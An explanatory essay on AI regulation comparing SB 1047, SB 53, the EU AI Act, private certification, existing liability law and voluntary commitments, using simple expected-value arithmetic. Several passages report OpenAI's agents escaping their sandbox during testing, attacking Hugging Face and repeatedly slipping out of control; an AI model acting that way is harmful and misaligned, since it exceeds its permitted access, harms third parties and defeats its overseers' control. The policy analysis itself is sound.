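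The lobbyists got part of what they wanted. The final Act eased the paperwork for open-source developers but kept the duties for models with systemic risk.

Technical standards may matter more than the text of the Act. The Act states many duties for high-risk systems in general terms, and private standards bodies work out the details. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The interview evidence about this process is worrying but thin. One expert said industry was overrepresented in standards bodies but gave no numbers, and another suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the work. The standards did arrive late, which was one reason the EU postponed the main high-risk duties, but standards are often late even when nobody delays them on purpose.

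The kind of capture one expects makes a great difference. The hypothetical bill from earlier had a net benefit of 12 units. Suppose lobbyists weaken it until it removes only 5 units of harm at a cost of 2. The public loses most of the benefit but is still 3 units better off than with no law. Now suppose the weakened bill also keeps out rivals, and the resulting higher prices and lost inventions do the public another 10 units of harm. People would then be right to oppose the bill, because it would leave them 7 units worse off than no law.

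The risk that companies will water down a bill is usually a reason to fight over amendments, although a weak law can do damage if it overrides stronger ones or protects companies from lawsuits. The risk that companies will use a bill to shut out competitors can be a reason to vote against it. Some cases are mixed. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Such a law would cost the large companies nothing and might burden a start-up, but it would also make careless developers match careful ones, which is the purpose of a safety law.

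### What a government could actually run

Zhang cites *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that governments are badly placed to reduce AI risks. Much of the article is discouraging, but it reaches a different conclusion. Guha and colleagues compare four tools that governments might use, considering whether the technology for each exists and whether an agency could run it.

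| Tool | What developers must do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish facts about their models | Some facts are impossible to collect, and agencies need experts to check the rest |
| Registration | List their models with the government | The criteria may not track risk, and developers can evade them |
| Licensing | Get approval before building or releasing a model | Standards are hard to define, and the cost favours big companies |
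| Auditing | Let others check their models or procedures | Auditors may lack independence, and audits are expensive |

Guha and colleagues are most worried about licensing. They cite research linking lobbying by physicians to a higher chance that a state requires licences in health care, but also studies in which licensing improved the quality of care. Medical licensing may therefore be partly captured and still better than no licensing, so evidence of capture alone doesn't settle whether regulation is worthwhile.

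They recommend that developers report harmful incidents to the government, and that a public body oversee private auditors, much as one already oversees the auditors of company accounts in the United States. They advise against a new agency for all AI. They also suggest asking whether a law on something other than AI would work better. For example, inspecting laboratories that synthesize genetic material but don't belong to the industry's own screening group might do more to prevent biological weapons.

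SB 1047 comes out of this comparison fairly well, since it relied on incident reports and outside audits and not on licences.

Staffing is a problem for any of these tools. Guha and colleagues note that the US Justice Department listed one attorney for its programme on civil rights and AI, and had requested 24 staff. But even Dean Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts hired capable experts.

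### Ball's competing certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) tries to design a form of governance that avoids the faults of both markets and governments. He considers a central regulator, controls on computing hardware, lawsuits and international agreements before offering his own plan.

He opposes a central regulator partly because AI companies and other groups could capture it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all stand to lose business to AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. He also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to deal with customers who misuse a model. A phone company can't be sued because a swindler used a telephone. Judges and juries without expertise would set the standards, and only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims.

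Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private certifiers. AI developers could choose one, meet its safety standards and submit to yearly audits. In return, victims could not sue a certified developer for harm that users caused by misusing its models. They could still sue if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from the developer's own use of a model, such as a system that escapes during testing.

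The danger is a race to the bottom, in which developers choose the most lenient certifier and certifiers relax their standards to attract them. Ball's remedy is to let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which removes protection from every developer it certified. Careful companies then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers, because they could lose their protection if the certifier overlooks a problem at another company and disaster follows.

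For this to work, the commission has to discover negligence, preferably before a disaster, and then be willing to remove legal protection from several powerful companies at once. Those companies would lobby hard against it. The plan gives the government a narrower job than a central regulator would have, which probably helps, but political pressure would be greatest on this part of the job. The penalty also has to deter companies from choosing a lax certifier. Ball does not say whether companies that lost their protection could sign up with another certifier the next day. If they could, the penalty would be a weak deterrent.

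Ball describes the choice between certification and ordinary liability as "a kind of market test", because developers can pick whichever system they prefer. But developers will prefer the system that is cheaper for them. The people whom a misused model might injure lose the right to sue under certification and have no say in the choice, so a plan could pass this test and still leave them worse off.

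The certifiers would also need to be independent of the industry while hiring many of their experts from it. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who come from the industry. Neither measure addresses the certifiers' own incentive to keep their clients. Guha and colleagues mention paying auditors from a common pool, which might address it.

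## What would happen without the law

The invented example gave "no law" a value of zero, which kept the arithmetic simple. In practice, the baseline is whatever would happen if the legislature rejected the AI bill. Courts would still apply negligence and consumer law, companies would still make promises about safety, other states and the EU would still have their own rules, and federal officials could still improvise. A better bill might also pass later.

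Critics of an AI bill tend to rely on one part of what would happen without it. John Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, relies on existing law, and Zhang relies on the companies themselves. Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 as a member of Congress, prefers a better law later. He told the San Francisco news site Mission Local in 2026 that he did not regret opposing the bill, because the federal level was the better place to regulate. Opponents of a bill in a fourth state can point to the three states that AEI lists, since a company is unlikely to write one safety plan for California and a laxer one for Ohio. Hardly anyone defends federal improvisation as a plan, though the federal government improvised a good deal in 2026.

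Whether a bill does more good than harm can depend on what would happen without it. The bill in the example removed 20 units of harm at a cost of 8. If negligence suits would have prevented 15 of those 20 anyway, the bill prevents only 5 more and leaves society 3 units worse off. Someone who rejects the bill for that reason is comparing two real arrangements, as Demsetz asked, but still has to show that the suits would prevent that much harm.

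### Sign now or hold out

In *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, published in September 2024 while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk, the Stanford security researcher Herbert Lin urged him to sign it. Lin granted that the industry's objections were "not frivolous" and would very likely require further amendments. But he thought a veto would entrench the status quo. The bill's opponents would claim a victory and, because they were content without significant regulation, would have little reason to work on an alternative. If Newsom signed, they would have a reason to help fix a law they disliked. Lin noted that Anthropic had asked for specific changes and got many of them, while most other AI companies seemed to have opposed the bill on principle.

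Suppose the bill is worth 12 and a better one would be worth 20. If rejection brings the better bill with probability *p* and otherwise brings no law, worth 0, then rejection is worth 20*p*. Rejection is better than passage only if *p* exceeds 12/20, or 60 percent. If legislators have a 25 percent chance of later improving the bill to 20, passing it is worth 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 20 = 14, and *p* must exceed 70 percent.

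Delay raises it further. If the better bill would arrive a year late and its benefits are spread over ten years, it is worth 18. A risk that the bill turns out badly and nobody can repeal it has the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, the bill has a 20 percent chance of doing lasting net harm of 5 and otherwise keeps its expected value of 14.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Value of passing the bill | Value of the better bill | Chance needed to justify rejection |
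|---|---|---|---|
| The bill never changes | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| It has a 25% chance of improvement to 20 | 14 | 20 | 70% |
| The better bill would come a year late | 14 | 18 | 78% |
| The bill has a 20% chance of lasting harm | 10.2 | 18 | 57% |

Lin claimed that signing raises the chance of improvement and that a veto lowers *p*. Events have tested the second claim fairly directly.

### What followed the veto

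The veto did not entrench the status quo for long. Newsom convened a working group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how he built a new bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. This does little to refute Lin's prediction that opponents of SB 1047 would have little reason to work on an alternative, because Wiener wrote both bills.

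The new law, SB 53, was weaker than SB 1047. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. SB 1047 had versions of all three. SB 53 dropped the shutdown switch and the yearly outside audits, and it does not forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, far below what SB 1047 would have allowed. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill also lost its liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it.

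SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its record so far is limited. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The law makes a company follow its own published framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI had put this model in that category. The company replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

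The bigger test came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. At a hearing in August, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, but he wrote the bill, and a law can cover an attack without preventing it.

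The veto was therefore followed by SB 53, a third outcome besides the better bill and no law, which the simple calculation has to include. If rejecting a bill leads at least to a weak law worth 6, rejection is the better choice when 20*p* + 6(1 − *p*) exceeds 12, which lowers the required probability from 60 to 43 percent. Nobody knows whether SB 53 is worth half as much as SB 1047 would have been. Someone who thought SB 1047 would have done more harm than good may consider SB 53 the better law.

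Lin's other claim is harder to check because Newsom never signed the bill. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and have since called for a stronger SB 53, which looks like the cooperation Lin hoped for. But they did so after their own agents had attacked another company, and the attack probably changed their minds more than the law did. Lin's reasoning also has a gap, because a company that dislikes a law has an incentive to make it cheaper to obey, which may or may not make it better for everyone else.

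### Whether rules get revised

The legal scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser give a more general reason not to treat a vote on a bill as final, which is that legislators get more than one attempt. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), they say that the choice between acting now and waiting is false because it assumes a single attempt. A government that acts now may aim at the wrong target, like the early railway authorities who feared that passengers would suffocate at 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. A government that waits is also making a decision, much as if it let pollution continue before starting to clean up.

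They admit that rules are difficult to revise in practice. Because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability, rules are "more likely to persist than to be revisited", even when the evidence has changed. If so, the 25 percent chance of improvement may be too high, and the risk of being stuck with a bad law deserves more weight. They propose giving regulators a continuing duty to gather evidence and adjust the rules. SB 53 partly does this. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, though its reporting duty generates less evidence because it excludes the year's best-known incident.

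The EU AI Act is a good test because legislators have already revised it. Its duties for high-risk uses were supposed to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, and they now start in December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

The EU changed its rules fairly quickly, but it did so before companies had to comply with these duties, so it can't have learned from how the duties worked. One reason for the change was that the technical standards were late. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser mention commentators who also saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed the EU to go easier on large American AI companies. The EU kept most of the duties and changed the timetable, which fits both the claim that rules can change and the admission that they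 tend to persist.

The delay may have been sensible, since companies would have struggled to meet unfinished requirements. But it shows that revision can reduce a law's benefits as well as increase them. Suppose the bill in the example has a 25 percent chance of being improved to 20 and an equal chance of being cut to 3 by lobbyists. Passing it is then worth 11.75, slightly less than if it could not be revised. The possibility of revision helps Lin's case only if improvement is more likely than dilution or would change the bill's value by more.

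### Existing law

Chisholm gives five reasons to go slowly on new AI rules. The first four concern the faults of an alarmed public and cautious regulators. For example, an agency that approves a deadly drug faces hearings, while nobody notices the patients who die because it delayed a good one. These are reasons to doubt a new law, but they provide little evidence about what would happen without it.

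Chisholm's fifth reason is that existing law already covers AI, because it regulates conduct and harm whatever the technology. Fraud committed with a voice clone is still fraud, and civil-rights law applies to hiring by algorithm. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal held the airline negligent and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm thinks liability gives developers a strong reason to prevent harm, and that thousands of judges deciding real disputes will learn more than a legislature guessing at future ones.

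California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed on November 16, 2026, gives this argument considerable support. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its title page, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part, but the state did not need an AI-specific law to sue. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

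Other states have taken similar action. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June for public nuisance and under the state's deceptive practices law. In August, a coalition said the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

None of this yet shows that existing law works well. The California suit came four months after the attack, and a court still has to decide whether careless testing of an AI model is a public nuisance. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described product liability claims over consumer AI as "untested theories". OpenAI was already subject to these laws when its agents got loose, so the threat of a suit did not prevent that attack, though it may have prevented others.

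The clearest weakness is a lack of information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. Other companies may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standard, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Without something like it, both sides are guessing at the size of the danger a law would reduce.

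Chisholm allows for rules made before anyone is hurt, but says lawmakers should name the danger, show where current law falls short, and fit the remedy to the gap. A duty to report escapes during testing would seem to meet these conditions. Maarten Herbosch takes a similar position in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*. He criticizes both the EU AI Act and a freeze on regulation, and would add narrow duties, such as keeping good documentation, to established law. AI systems are often too complex for anyone to explain their outputs, so a victim may have trouble proving what the developer did wrong unless the developer kept records.

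### Voluntary promises

Companies keep some of their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores were based only on what companies had disclosed, so some that scored zero may have protected their weights without saying so. Even so, the public had no way to check those promises and could not have relied on them.

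A company can also withdraw a promise once it becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, KQED reports. These promises matter most for catastrophic risk and are also the most expensive to keep.

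After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI voluntarily let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, and much of what the public knows comes from their report. But OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier, and the groups agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response to the attack. An auditor with legal powers could have asked about both.

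SB 53 is a modest addition to this baseline. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The company can change the plan, but it risks a penalty for ignoring the plan or lying about following it.

### Federal improvisation

Congress has not yet passed the federal law Khanna hoped for. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate then removed by 99 votes to 1, as Herbosch recounts. The ban would have blocked the states' rules without putting federal rules in their place. More recently, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. SB 1047 would have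 required much the same two years earlier.

Without a statute, the executive branch acted on its own. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. In October an analysis on the legal website Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

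Someone who rejects a licensing law because licences are slow and costly, a common reason for opposing AI bills, may end up with something like licences anyway, without a statute to set the standards. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. A statute at least lets companies read the rules and voters criticize them.

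Improvisation's one real advantage is speed. The Commerce Department could act before any harm occurred, while California had to wait for an attack and then prepare a lawsuit. But a check before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which began during a company's internal tests. And people planning for the next danger cannot count on officials to improvise again or to choose the right target.

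### Halting AI

Supporters of strict regulation can also idealize a baseline, by assuming that society would stay as safe as it is now if AI stopped advancing. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes this mistake and credits the idea to the writer Lewis Anslow. Its main example is nuclear power. The campaigners who delayed it were not asking for more coal, but coal met the growing demand for electricity.

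The post applies the same reasoning to AI. If development stopped today, people would still use existing models to spread disinformation, and employers would still find new ways to automate work with them. Society might also lose productivity gains that could have paid for a basic income or other help for people who lost their jobs. Wiener gave Mission Local a related reason for not supporting a full pause, which is that anyone can already download countless open models, many of them developed overseas.

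In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Its supporters need not commit the nirvana fallacy, since they can accept that today's models will keep doing harm and still think that much more capable ones would do far worse.

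The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. One commenter on the post observed that nuclear power was meant to replace a harmful source of energy, while AI that makes pictures replaces artists, who were not harming anyone. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes the choice as one between two sets of risks and leaves open whether to speed up, favour safer technologies, or "shut it all down".
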